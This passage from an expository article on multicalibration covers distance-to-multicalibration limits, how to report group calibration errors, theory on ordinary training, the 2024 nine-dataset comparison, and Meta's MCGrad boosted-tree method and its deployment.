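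### Distance to a multicalibrated predictor

Another way to measure the error is to calculate how much the predictions would have to change, on average, to become perfectly multicalibrated. Derhake, Devic and colleagues prove in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* that no finite amount of data can determine this distance in general.

One example has three equally common types of people, with true risks of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 + α. One group contains the first two types, the other contains the last two, and the model predicts 0.5 for everyone. If α is zero, both groups have an average risk of 0.5, so the model is perfectly multicalibrated and its distance from perfect multicalibration is zero. If α is even slightly above zero, the second group's average risk is 0.5 + α/2. A constant prediction within each group would then have to be 0.5 in the first and 0.5 + α/2 in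 the second, which is impossible because both groups contain the second type. Only the true risks are now perfectly multicalibrated on both groups, so the distance is the average gap between them and the model's predictions, which is more than 0.3. Since α can be arbitrarily small, no sample size is large enough to always distinguish the two cases reliably.

This jump shouldn't worry a hospital much, because when α is tiny, the model's error on each group is tiny too. The distance jumps only because it is measured to a perfectly multicalibrated model. Derhake and colleagues show that the largest size-weighted distance to calibration within any single group has no such jump. But a low value of this measure doesn't mean a small change to the model would remove the remaining error.

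Requiring calibration on all intersections of the groups as well corrects the distance measure. In the example, the second type becomes its own group with a true risk of 0.2, so the distance is about 0.3 whether or not α is zero. But k groups can create up to about 2^k cells, and checking them all may require data on a number of people that grows exponentially with k.

Suppose each cell corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no features, and the model predicts 0.5 everywhere. Either every outcome is a fair coin flip, or half of the cells always have the outcome and the other half never do. The data can't distinguish these two cases until at least two people fall in the same cell. With 20 features there are about a million cells, and the first repeat comes after roughly 1,300 people, so an ordinary dataset can distinguish them. With 59 features, the first repeat comes after about a billion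 people.

Derhake and colleagues also prove that checking is feasible when the cells are few and large, though their bound is loose. For four equal cells and ε = 0.05, the bound exceeds 400,000 people before including constants and logarithms, and the resulting upper limit on the distance is at least 0.22.

### What to report

An institution should fix its groups before looking at the outcomes, and publish their number and the rule that generated them. Automatic searches find errors nobody thought to look for, but some of the groups they find are meaningless. In an Orange County version of the tablet example, the worst group after recalibration depended partly on survey weights and on whether the statisticians had filled in a missing answer about telephones.

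The minimum group size should follow from the error that matters. This table applies to 1,000 groups with an outcome rate of one half. The last column widens the interval enough to cover all the groups at once with 95% confidence:

| Members in each group | Typical largest gap by chance | 95% margin for one group | 95% margin for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.085 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
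| 1,600 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

To rule out errors above 0.05 in every group, the test set needs about 1,600 members of each group. For rare outcomes, the minimum should be a number of expected events rather than people. The report should list groups below the minimum as untested, so that readers don't assume they passed.

Simulation can account for both overlap and rare outcomes. The analyst keeps the predictions and groups fixed, draws new outcomes using the predicted probabilities, and records the largest error. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large the maximum error would typically be for a perfectly calibrated model on the same groups. If the real maximum is above 95% of the simulated ones, that is evidence of miscalibration somewhere.

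The report should define the worst group and give its size and its error with an uncertainty interval, preferably estimated on a second sample that wasn't used to choose the group. In the example of 1,000 perfectly calibrated groups, the group with a gap of 0.085 would typically have a gap of only 0.02 in a new sample of 400 people.

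## When ordinary training is already multicalibrated: theory from 2019 and the 2024 comparison

Post-processing helps only if the original model has group errors to correct, and some models have hardly any. Bharti and colleagues found that their logistic regressions and random forests were well calibrated on every group they checked, without any adjustment. Such models come from ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data and ignores groups. Two theorems explain how ERM can still produce calibration on groups, and a large 2024 comparison tested how often it does.

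### Low loss leaves little room for group errors

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, compare a model's loss with the lowest loss that anyone could achieve knowing each person's features and group membership. The difference is the model's excess loss. For squared loss, it equals the average squared distance between the model's predictions and the true probabilities given that information. They prove that, for a group with a given share of the population,

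calibration error on the group ≤ 2 × √(excess loss / share).

Within the group, the calibration error can't exceed the average distance between the predictions and the true probabilities, because averaging over people with the same prediction can only cancel errors. That average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance. In the worst case, all of the population's squared distance falls on this group, so the formula divides by the group's share of the population. These steps give the bound without the factor of 2, which the theorem includes only to cover a second, related measure of error.

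Suppose a model's excess loss is 0.0025. Even without the factor of 2, the bound is 0.07 for a group that makes up half of the population and 0.5 for a group that makes up 1%, which is too loose to be useful.

The theorem can't certify a particular real model, because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss and so nobody can measure the model's excess loss. But it helps explain when ERM will fail. There may be too little training data. The class of models may be too simple, as with the regression that adds an effect for sex to an effect for age and predicts 0.3 in all four cells. Its excess loss is 0.01, however much data it gets. Or the features may not reveal who belongs to the group. If a hospital doesn't record smoking, and half of the patients with identical records are smokers with a risk of 0.4 while the rest have a risk of 0.2, then the excess loss is again 0.01 and no amount of training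 will lower it.

In the worst case, no algorithm can do much better than ERM. Liu and colleagues construct problems in which any model learned from n examples has a calibration error of order 1/√(pn) on a group with share p. Since pn is the number of group members in the training data, this is about the error in estimating the group's average outcome from those data. For a group of 390 people, it is about 0.05.

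They also trained logistic regressions on the Adult income data and compared outcome rates between groups at each tenth of the score range. The 95% intervals for men and women overlapped at every tenth, as did those for racial groups, even when the model had no access to the attribute being compared. Combinations of race and gender were also close to calibrated. Overlapping intervals are a lenient test, though, because a group of 500 people has about 50 in each tenth, and the interval can then extend 14 percentage points either side.

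More training data did not help with balance, the requirement that people with the same outcome get the same average score in every group. Liu and colleagues prove that if groups have different outcome rates and the outcome is uncertain, a model with low excess loss must violate balance. They conclude that calibration is a suitable standard of fairness only for people who would consider ordinary training fair if it had enough data. This is a serious objection to relying on multicalibration alone, but the requirement is still useful because ordinary training can fail to meet even this standard when groups are small or models are simple.

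### Large networks can absorb their own corrections

The first theorem applies only to models that are close to the true probabilities. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, drop this condition. Their network only has to be about as good as the best network of its size, and even that best network may be far from the true probabilities.

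The proof combines the 2017 correction step with the fact that a corrected network is itself a slightly larger network:

1. Suppose that a network f with n nodes has an error that a small network c with k nodes can detect, so that E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))] = β.
2. Adding β × c(x, f(x)) to the predictions, and clipping them to between 0 and 1, lowers the squared loss by at least β².
3. The corrected predictor is a network with n + k + 2 nodes, because clipping takes two.
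4. The lowest achievable loss can only fall as networks grow, and it always lies between 0 and 1. It can therefore drop by more than α between n and n + k + 2 nodes for at most (k + 2)/α values of n.
5. At every other size, a network whose loss is within ε of the best for that size has |β| ≤ √(α + ε) for every such c.

The exceptions in step 4 are "unlucky" sizes, at which a slightly larger network would be much better. A single node can test whether someone has all four of the given yes-or-no attributes by adding them up, subtracting 3 and replacing negative results with zero. Restricting the test to a range of predictions takes about five more nodes, so this example uses k = 6. With a perfectly trained network and a tolerance of 0.05, α is 0.0025 and at most 8/0.0025 = 3,200 sizes are unlucky. A size chosen at random between one and a million nodes will almost certainly not be one of them.

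As with the first theorem, though, the protection weakens for small groups, because the tolerance applies to an average over the whole population. If the people who pass the test make up 1% of the population, keeping their error below 0.05 requires a tolerance of 0.0005. At that tolerance, up to 32 million sizes may be unlucky, and the network's loss has to be within 0.00000025 of the best for its size.

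Błasiok and colleagues don't know whether networks have that many unlucky sizes, but they show that a simpler kind of model does. Suppose the outcome is the majority result of 101 coin flips and a model can use only 100 of them. Its errors have a correlation above 0.03 with the flip it leaves out, and any model that uses fewer flips has the same problem. Adding a small penalty to the loss for each node avoids unlucky sizes. If a correction would lower the loss by more than the penalty for its extra nodes, minimizing the penalized loss would already have produced the larger network.

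The argument requires a model that can incorporate the correction. Logistic regression can't, because a weighted sum of features can't express a rule like "women under 60 whose prediction is between 0.3 and 0.4". Even over the whole population, the logistic regression model with the lowest loss may not be calibrated. Decision trees can represent such rules, but nobody has an algorithm that provably finds the tree with the lowest squared loss.

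The theorem also assumes unlimited data and computing power, which Błasiok and colleagues call highly unrealistic. It applies to a network with nearly the lowest possible loss, and there is no proof that gradient descent, the usual training method, finds such a network. They think the theorem may be more relevant to large language models, which typically see each training example only once, so that training directly targets the loss on new data. They warn against concluding that a well-trained network is automatically fair. A better lesson for developers is that if a network is miscalibrated on any group, its loss can still be lowered.

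### Nine datasets and 45,000 corrections

When Błasiok and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no experiments that measured multicalibration in large networks. Hansen and colleagues supplied them a year later, along with tests of much simpler models:

| Dataset | Examples | Outcome to predict | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 195,665 | A Californian earns over $50,000 | 9 |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | A client opens a term deposit after a call | 15 |
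| Credit Default | 30,000 | A Taiwanese cardholder defaults | 13 |
| HMDA | 114,185 | A lender accepts a Texan's mortgage application | 12 |
| MEPS | 11,079 | A US household makes ten or more medical visits | 14 |
| CelebA | 202,599 | Hair colour in a photograph | 18 |
| Camelyon17 | 455,954 | A tissue image contains a tumour | 17 |
| Civil Comments | 447,998 | An online comment is toxic | 13 |
| Amazon Polarity | 399,980 | A product review is positive | 15 |

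The paper describes 10 to 20 overlapping groups per dataset. Most are defined by one or two attributes, such as "Black women" or "married, over 60". For comments and reviews, the groups depend on the text, for example whether a review contains the word "book". Every group makes up at least 0.5% of its dataset.

Hansen and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% to choose settings and 20% as a fixed test set. They divided the training data between training the model and correcting it. The share reserved for correction ranged from 1% to 100% on the five tabular datasets, and was 20% or 40% on images and text. Uncorrected models were trained on all the training data, so correction came out ahead only if its benefit outweighed the loss of those training examples.

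Hansen and colleagues compared two kinds of multicalibration algorithm. One was the 2017 algorithm, with ten bins and four different tolerances. The other came from *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2023), which treats the problem as a repeated game. One player chooses predictions, and the other looks for a group and a prediction range where those predictions are too high or too low. Each player follows a standard learning rule such as Hedge, which keeps a weight on every option and lowers the weights of those that have done badly. If both players do nearly as well over many rounds as their best fixed choice would have, no group can be left with a large error. Different rules give different algorithms, and Hansen and colleagues tested six. In four, the second player always picks the largest error it can find. In the other two, both players use Hedge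 or a variant.

They also tested three older methods that ignore groups. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the model's outputs, temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant, and isotonic regression adjusts the predictions with a non-decreasing step function. They ran the multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times in total. For each model and method, the tables list the setting with the lowest worst-group error on the data reserved for choosing settings. The errors below are smoothed calibration errors on the worst group in the test set.

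### Tabular data

For small neural networks, the results were as follows, with accuracy in per cent in brackets:

| Dataset | Untreated | 2017 algorithm | Game-based | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 0.058 (81.2) | 0.063 (61.5) | 0.055 (81.0) | 0.057 (81.1) |
| Bank Marketing | 0.046 (90.1) | 0.039 (87.9) | 0.039 (90.0) | 0.040 (90.0) |
| Credit Default | 0.061 (81.9) | 0.049 (78.1) | 0.073 (78.1) | 0.059 (78.1) |
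| HMDA | 0.092 (82.4) | 0.076 (75.4) | 0.065 (82.9) | 0.071 (83.1) |
| MEPS | 0.086 (86.4) | 0.104 (83.5) | 0.076 (86.4) | 0.089 (86.4) |

Outside HMDA, no method lowered the worst-group error by more than 0.012. On MEPS, the game-based algorithm's improvement from 0.086 to 0.076 is well within the noise, since the standard deviations across five training splits are 0.015 and 0.018. When Hansen and colleagues trained untreated networks on MEPS again for another experiment, the error was 0.100.

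Even those standard deviations understate the uncertainty, because every split used the same test set. The MEPS test set has only about 195 people aged 65 to 79. If their predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfectly calibrated model would have a ten-bin error of about 0.07 on this group by chance.

The 2017 algorithm's accuracy figures show a different problem. On each of MEPS, Bank Marketing and Credit Default, its results are the same to three decimal places for all six kinds of model, from neural networks to naive Bayes (a simple method that treats the features as independent and tends to give overconfident probabilities). Such close agreement would be unlikely if the correction had started from six different models.

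The likely explanation is that the selected setting used all the training data for the correction. When no data were left to train a model, Hansen and colleagues started the algorithm from a prediction of 1/2 for everyone. The resulting predictor uses no information about people except which of the groups they belong to. They don't say that this happened, but it is consistent with the 83.5% accuracy on MEPS, which is close to the 83.1% from always predicting fewer than ten visits.

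The selection rule made this outcome possible because it was based only on calibration error, and a predictor that makes few distinctions is easy to calibrate. On ACS Income, the version of the 2017 algorithm selected under this rule lowered the network's accuracy from 81.2% to 61.5%. An institution that chose its settings this way could make a good model much less accurate without improving its calibration.

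This changes how to read the largest improvements on MEPS:

| Model | Untreated | 2017 algorithm | Game-based | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

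The error for naive Bayes fell from 0.287 to 0.104, but the algorithm probably replaced the model rather than repairing it. The game-based algorithm's results are also identical for the last three models. Isotonic regression reduced the naive Bayes error to 0.122 with no settings to tune. The support vector machine's error is high partly because Hansen and colleagues treated its yes-or-no answers as probabilities of 1 and 0.

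Their main conclusion is that tabular models that are calibrated overall also tend to be multicalibrated. The tables support this well for the three smaller datasets, but less well for ACS Income and HMDA, which have more than 100,000 examples each. The 2017 algorithm cut logistic regression's worst-group error from 0.063 to 0.037 on ACS Income and from 0.101 to 0.040 on HMDA, and accuracy rose slightly on both. With isotonic regression, the errors were 0.066 and 0.087. The paper describes the gains on ACS Income as 0.01 or less, but logistic regression's error fell by 0.026.

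A second set of groups, based on attributes such as education, working hours and type of loan, makes the difference clearer:

| Dataset and model | Untreated | 2017 algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income, neural network | 0.059 (81.1) | 0.035 (80.3) | 0.054 (81.1) |
| ACS Income, logistic regression | 0.116 (77.9) | 0.038 (78.0) | 0.105 (77.5) |
| HMDA, random forest | 0.053 (86.8) | 0.027 (86.6) | 0.046 (86.9) |
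| HMDA, logistic regression | 0.168 (82.7) | 0.026 (86.2) | 0.115 (75.4) |

The corrected logistic regression on HMDA gained 3.5 points of accuracy, so the groups must have contained information about the outcome that the original model missed. This fits the theory, because logistic regression can't represent corrections that apply to a group only within a range of predictions. With a simple model and plenty of data, multicalibration can be worth trying even if the model looks calibrated overall.

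### Images and text

Larger models on larger datasets benefited more often. The table again gives the worst-group error, with accuracy in brackets. ViT is a vision transformer, DistilBERT is a small language model, and the others are convolutional networks:

| Dataset and model | Untreated | 2017 algorithm | Game-based | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, ViT | 0.076 (96.5) | 0.018 (97.8) | 0.044 (97.3) | 0.031 (97.7) |
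| Camelyon17, DenseNet-121 | 0.047 (97.4) | 0.018 (97.0) | 0.055 (96.7) | 0.047 (97.2) |
| CelebA, ViT | 0.068 (92.0) | 0.031 (92.6) | 0.037 (92.5) | 0.057 (92.2) |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 0.028 (94.5) | 0.024 (93.4) | 0.033 (93.4) | 0.051 (93.3) |
| Civil Comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 (91.5) | 0.043 (91.5) | 0.043 (91.5) | 0.032 (91.6) |
| Amazon Polarity, ResNet-56 | 0.094 (86.7) | 0.047 (84.8) | 0.081 (86.3) | 0.078 (86.3) |

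The 2017 algorithm clearly improved every model except ResNet-50 on CelebA, which started with the lowest error. All the corrected models still use the original network, because at least 60% of the training data always went to training that network.

On Camelyon17, the vision transformer's error fell from 0.076 to 0.018. Isotonic regression, which doesn't use the hospital or slide an image came from, reduced it to 0.031, so correcting the model's overall calibration was enough to achieve about three quarters of the improvement. On Civil Comments, isotonic regression did better than both multicalibration methods. But it did not improve DenseNet-121 on Camelyon17, and it achieved only a third of the 2017 algorithm's gain on Amazon Polarity. In these two cases, the errors probably differed between groups, so a single adjustment applied to every example could not remove them.

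These networks needed more correction than small ones did on tabular data. Hansen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the networks' internal features don't capture the groups well enough. Overfitting is another possible reason. The networks went through their training data between 5 and 50 times, and a model can fit examples it has seen that often much better than new ones. The theorem about large networks assumes low loss on the population, which low loss on the training set doesn't guarantee.

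### Tuning, held-out data and accuracy

The multicalibration algorithms need a lot of tuning. At least 15 different configurations of the game-based algorithms, including the share of data reserved for correction, were best for at least one of the 30 combinations of tabular dataset and model. Trying every setting for one tabular model took one to two hours with 100,000 examples for correction, and longer for the large networks. The game-based algorithms were less sensitive to their settings than the 2017 algorithm, but when tuned, the 2017 algorithm did better in 17 of the 24 tabular comparisons with a statistically distinguishable difference.

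Examples used for correction are also unavailable for training. For neural networks on HMDA, Hansen and colleagues got the lowest worst-group calibration error when they held back 40% of the training data, but the highest accuracy when they held back 10%. Accuracy was about 2 percentage points lower with 40% held back.

They therefore tested whether the same data could serve both purposes, by training each model on everything and then correcting it on the same examples. In theory this may fail in two ways. The correction may fit noise, or the model may already fit its training data so closely that no errors are left to find. The results for the 2017 algorithm depended heavily on the model:

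| Model | | ACS Income | HMDA | MEPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Untreated | 0.058 | 0.080 | 0.100 |
| | Corrected on training data | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.096 |
| Logistic regression | Untreated | 0.063 | 0.101 | 0.083 |
| | Corrected on training data | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.105 |
| Random forest | Untreated | 0.050 | 0.089 | 0.082 |
| | Corrected on training data | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.221 |

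Reusing the training data for post-processing worked for the neural networks and logistic regressions on the two large datasets, with no loss of accuracy. For the networks, it gave lower errors than holding data back, which weakens the paper's claim that post-processing can't improve on ordinary training for networks on tabular data.

Random forests got much worse. A forest's prediction for someone in its training data comes partly from trees trained on that person's outcome, so nearly everyone in the training data with a prediction of 0.8 may have the outcome. The algorithm then raises those predictions towards 1, which makes them too high for new people. On Credit Default, most models had higher error after correction with reused training data than with held-out data, though the held-out versions were probably the predictors that used only people's groups.

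Hansen and colleagues recommend first trying a standard calibration method such as isotonic regression and then checking the worst group, since this takes almost no time. The 2017 algorithm is worth adding when a group still has a large error and there are on the order of 100,000 examples or more. Whoever tunes it should look for the lowest calibration error that still meets a minimum accuracy.

### Few groups, and mostly large ones

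The comparison provides little evidence about the large number of intersecting groups that motivated multicalibration. A model that does well on 9 to 18 groups could still do badly on many of the 62,200 conjunctions in the ten-attribute dataset. Hansen and colleagues defined their groups by hand because they wanted groups that practitioners would care about.

Testing smaller groups would have required more data. Credit Default has 225 married people over 60, about 45 of them in the test set. The second set of groups for MEPS includes one with 124 members, about 25 of them in the test set. A perfectly calibrated model could easily have a ten-bin error of 0.2 on so few people. This is probably why the worst-group error on the second MEPS set was between about 0.16 and 0.31 for every method and model.

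The largest models had about 90 million parameters, far fewer than current language models, and every task had a yes-or-no outcome. Hansen and colleagues also tuned the large networks only once, on all the training data, and kept the same settings when they held some data back. This may have put the corrected versions at a slight disadvantage. Researchers at Meta tested post-processing on combinatorially many groups only later, using methods that need much less tuning.

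## Boosted-tree methods and use at Meta, 2023 to 2026

The algorithms in the 2024 comparison require the user to list the groups, and most also need a lot of tuning. Listing 15 groups is easy, but a model with hundreds of features has far more intersections than anyone can write down. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers moved to an approach in which the user only names features and a standard regression method finds the groups. Meta now applies one of these methods to hundreds of its models.

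### A regression at each level of the prediction

The change began when Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023) gave a new description of multicalibration in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*. They consider a class of functions H, such as linear models or decision trees, that contains every rescaled and shifted version of its members. They prove that a predictor is multicalibrated on H exactly when, among the people who receive any given prediction v, no function in H has a lower squared error than v.

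The proof uses a version of the 2017 correction step. If some h is correlated with the errors for people with prediction v, then adding a suitable multiple of h to their predictions lowers their squared error.

This leads to a simple algorithm, level-set boosting:

1. Round everyone's prediction to a multiple of 1/m.
2. For each of these values, run an ordinary regression on only the people who have it.
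3. Replace their predictions with the regression's output, rounded again.
4. Repeat until the squared error stops falling.

Any regression software can do the second step, and nobody has to relabel the data with the predictor's errors, as the 2017 algorithm does.

Globus-Harris and colleagues also show when multicalibration on H makes a predictor as accurate as the features allow. This happens exactly when, for any set of people whose true probabilities differ, some function in H predicts their outcomes better than a constant does. Functions that add an effect for sex to an effect for age fail this condition because they can't beat a constant 0.3 in the four-cell table, but trees that split on both attributes can. Adding more groups to H doesn't necessarily help, since a constant prediction stays close to multicalibrated even on a very long list of randomly chosen groups.

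The algorithm's weakness is the rounding. With 100,000 people and 20 levels, each regression uses data from 5,000 people on average, and some use far fewer. The user also has to choose m, and a bad choice affects every round.

### Trees that ask two questions

Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, avoid rounding during training by treating the model's prediction as one more feature. Each tree splits on whether the prediction is at least some value and whether the person belongs to some group, then assigns a number to each of the four resulting combinations. For example, subtracting a tree for women with predictions of at least 0.4 from one for women with predictions of at least 0.3 leaves a correction that applies only to women with predictions from 0.3 up to 0.4. A sum of such trees can therefore correct any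 group in any range of predictions, and standard software such as LightGBM can fit the whole sum in one run.

The theorem behind the method assumes what Jin and colleagues call loss saturation, meaning that a second run of the method would barely lower the squared error. If a second run would lower it by at most ε₁ and rounding the finished predictions raises it by ε₂, the multicalibration error is at most √(ε₁ + ε₂).

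An example shows what can go wrong when a second run would still help. Take four equally large cells, start with a prediction of 0.25 for everyone, and list the groups men, women, under 60, over 60 and the whole population:

| | Men under 60 | Men over 60 | Women under 60 | Women over 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Starting prediction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
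| After one run | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| After two runs | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

In the first run everyone has the same prediction, so the trees can only add an effect for sex to an effect for age. The result is right on average for each sex and each age group, but people with a prediction of 0.10 have a true rate of 0.15. In the second run, the new predictions themselves tell the four cells apart, and the trees can fix each one. That would lower the squared error by 0.05² = 0.0025, so the theorem allows a multicalibration error of 0.05 after the first run, which is exactly the error here. (The software version also lets a tree ask about two groups, and would get this example right in one run.)

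Jin and colleagues ran their method twice on real datasets and found that the second run helped very little. They tested it on census data with about 50 groups per task, on photographs of faces and skin lesions, and on online comments. The method matched or beat level-set boosting and an earlier bin-by-bin method, even though the researchers had tuned those two for the same bins they used to measure the error. But the user still has to supply the list of groups.

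### MCGrad, step by step

MCGrad, which Tax and colleagues developed at Meta, does away with the list. The user names features, such as age and country, and never has to define a group such as "adults in the US". It uses gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors left by the ones before it:

1. Set aside part of the labelled data for validation, and convert the existing model's predictions to log-odds.
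2. Fit a set of gradient-boosted trees to the remaining data, with the current prediction as an additional feature, and add their output to the log-odds.
3. Multiply the new log-odds by whatever constant minimizes the log loss (the cross-entropy defined earlier). The constant is usually slightly above 1, because boosting takes deliberately small steps and tends to stop short.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new predictions as the additional feature, until the log loss on the validation data stops falling.
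5. Refit everything on all the data, using the number of rounds that worked best.

Each leaf of a tree stands for a group crossed with a range of predictions, such as "women under 60 with predictions between 0.3 and 0.4". After one round, the new predictions are approximately right on average in all such regions, but the regions are defined by the old predictions. This is the problem in the table above, and it is why the algorithm repeats the step. If a further round changes nothing, the old and new predictions are the same, so the predictor is multicalibrated on the training data.

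The default settings limit which groups the trees can isolate. A tree has at most five leaves, so a path contains at most four splits. That is enough for two yes-or-no attributes and a range of predictions, but a group defined by four attributes uses all four splits, leaving none for the prediction. Later rounds can partly make up for this because the current prediction carries information from earlier trees.

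Every leaf must also contain at least 160 people, and the sum of f(x)(1 − f(x)) over its members must be at least 20. The second condition stops the trees from pushing predictions to zero for a few hundred low-risk people just because none of them happened to have the outcome. Reaching a sum of 20 takes only 80 people if their predictions are near 0.5, but about 2,000 if they are near 0.01. Both conditions are sensible precautions against fitting noise, but they prevent MCGrad from making a separate correction for a small group, or for a medium-sized group with a rare outcome.

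If the first round raises the validation loss, the stopping rule makes MCGrad return the original model unchanged, so the method is safe to try. However, the rule depends only on the average loss, so training may stop while a small group still has a large error. For example, removing an error of 0.1 from a group that makes up 1% of the population lowers the mean squared error by only 0.0001, and a little noise added elsewhere in the same round can outweigh that.

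### Eleven datasets

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 tabular datasets with between 11,079 and 3.2 million people, always starting from a logistic regression. They measured the error on two sets of groups. One was the set of fewer than 15 hand-defined groups per dataset from the 2024 comparison. The other was a large collection that they generated by combining features automatically. The error is the cumulative measure in standard deviations, for the group with the strongest evidence of miscalibration. The table gives the average reduction relative to the logistic regression, with the second row calculated from the paper's full results:

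| Method | Generated groups | Hand-defined groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad, all features | 56.1% | 54% |
| MCGrad, only the features that define the hand-defined groups | 14% | 58% |
| Discretization-free method | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| 2017 algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |

MCGrad's large lead on the generated groups comes mostly from using more features, as the second row shows. The discretization-free method and the 2017 algorithm received only the short list of hand-defined groups, so they were unlikely to correct errors on thousands of others. When MCGrad was limited to the same kind of information, it did about as well as the discretization-free method. On the hand-defined groups, this restricted version did slightly better than the full one. An institution that cares about particular groups may therefore get the best results by giving MCGrad only the features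 that define them.

The full version also did much more than recalibrate. On the nationwide income task, it lowered the log loss from 0.471 to 0.392, while the restricted version lowered it only to 0.461. Logistic regression misses many patterns that boosted trees can learn, so MCGrad in effect trained a better model on top of it. The benchmark doesn't include the obvious comparison with boosted trees trained from scratch on the same data.

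After MCGrad, the worst generated group was still more than five standard deviations from calibration on 8 of the 11 datasets, which the software's documentation treats as strong evidence of a problem. The remaining errors may be small, since even tiny errors can be detected in the largest datasets. On the employment task, with 3.2 million people, the worst group's deviation fell from 87 to 7 standard deviations, and the rescaled error fell from 0.027 to 0.002.

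MCGrad used between 20 and 35 rounds on four of the census tasks, and stopping after the first round more than doubled the error on 6 of the 11 datasets. This seems to be evidence against loss saturation, but the number of trees also differs, from 94 in one round to 3,290 in 35. Tax and colleagues don't report a single round with 3,290 trees, so some of the benefit may come from having more trees rather than from updating the predictions.

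MCGrad's clearest advantage is speed. It took about 20 microseconds per prediction regardless of the number of groups, because it doesn't go through a list of them. With 1,000 groups, the discretization-free method took 1,292 microseconds and the 2017 algorithm took 5,019. Meta's models make over a million MCGrad-corrected predictions per second. At the benchmark's speeds, that would need about 20 processors with MCGrad and about 5,000 with the 2017 algorithm.

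### Why the 2024 results looked worse

Tax and colleagues say their results contradict Hansen and colleagues' findings that isotonic regression is often as good as multicalibration and that practitioners may have to give up some accuracy to get multicalibration. The two studies mostly tested different things, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds.

Hansen and colleagues tried many kinds of model. On tabular data, poorly calibrated ones such as naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees gained the most, while models that were already calibrated overall usually gained little. Logistic regression, the only base model in the MCGrad benchmark, did improve on their two largest tabular datasets, which have 195,665 and 114,185 people. Six of the MCGrad benchmark's datasets have more than 600,000. Hansen and colleagues also checked only hand-defined groups, where MCGrad's lead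 is small. An error expressed in standard deviations grows with the size of the dataset, so a correction has more error to remove on a large one.

Where the studies overlap, they roughly agree. Tax and colleagues also report the worst hand-defined group's smoothed calibration error, the measure used in 2024:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | 2017 algorithm | MCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS | 0.082 | 0.105 | 0.076 |
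| Credit Default | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.057 | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| HMDA | 0.047 | 0.038 | 0.037 |

Post-processing still offers little improvement on small datasets. MCGrad brings no improvement on Credit Default, and on MEPS, isotonic regression, with an error of 0.071, does better than MCGrad. Even on the generated groups, MCGrad reduced the error by only about 3% on MEPS and 4% on Credit Default, compared with about two thirds on HMDA.

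MCGrad is more reliable than the 2024 methods. The 2017 algorithm worsened the worst-group result on MEPS and, on average, reduced the benchmark models' ability to rank people. MCGrad used the same default settings throughout and lowered the log loss on every dataset.

### Hundreds of models at Meta

A logistic regression is easy to improve, so the results from Meta's own systems are more informative. The first come from Looper, a platform that trains models, tests them on live traffic and automatically promotes those that perform better. All 27 models in the test were already gradient-boosted trees with Platt scaling. For 24 of them, the version with MCGrad performed significantly better in statistical terms and replaced the existing version.

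These results suggest that MCGrad can improve even boosted trees, though the comparison with Platt scaling favors MCGrad. Tax and colleagues give exact figures for four of the models. For two of these, the area under the precision–recall curve (PRAUC), which measures how well a model ranks people, rose by 24% and 33%. Platt scaling can't change PRAUC because it keeps everyone in the same order. Gains that large suggest the original models had a lot left to learn, and more ordinary training might have captured some of it.

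The second platform provided offline tests of 120 live models, and later of 65. In the first period, MCGrad improved log loss for 88.7% of the models, PRAUC for 76.7% and expected calibration error (ECE) for 86%. The table shows the range of changes, with models ranked separately on each measure:

| | Log loss | PRAUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First period, 120 models** | | | |
| Best tenth, at least | −26.5% | +3.6% | −93.9% |
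| Median | −1.4% | +0.3% | −53.8% |
| Worst tenth, at least | +0.02% | −2.1% | +7.6% |
| **Second period, 65 models** | | | |
| Best tenth, at least | −16.3% | +6.3% | −90.8% |
| Median | −0.9% | +0.1% | −58.2% |
| Worst tenth, at least | +1.8% | −4.9% | +26.2% |

For a typical production model, MCGrad halved the calibration error but barely changed the ranking. The median improvement in log loss was around 1%, compared with an average of 10.4% in the benchmark, as one would expect if the production models were much better to begin with.

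Calibration got worse for the worst tenth of the models, by at least 26% in the second period. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the deteriorated models and attributed most cases to engineers' mistakes. Some engineers had drawn the training and test data from different populations, and others had weighted the examples in only one set. This explanation is plausible because the stopping rule only protects a model on data like its validation set. But engineers elsewhere will make the same mistakes, and populations also change on their own, which the paper lists as a limitation of the method.

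None of these production figures measures the error in any group. Log loss, PRAUC and ECE measure performance across the whole population, so a model could improve on all three while becoming less accurate for a minority. Seven of the paper's eight authors work at Meta, and outsiders can't check the production results. The deployment is good evidence that the method runs at scale and usually improves predictions overall, but it is unknown whether it made Meta's models fairer to small groups.

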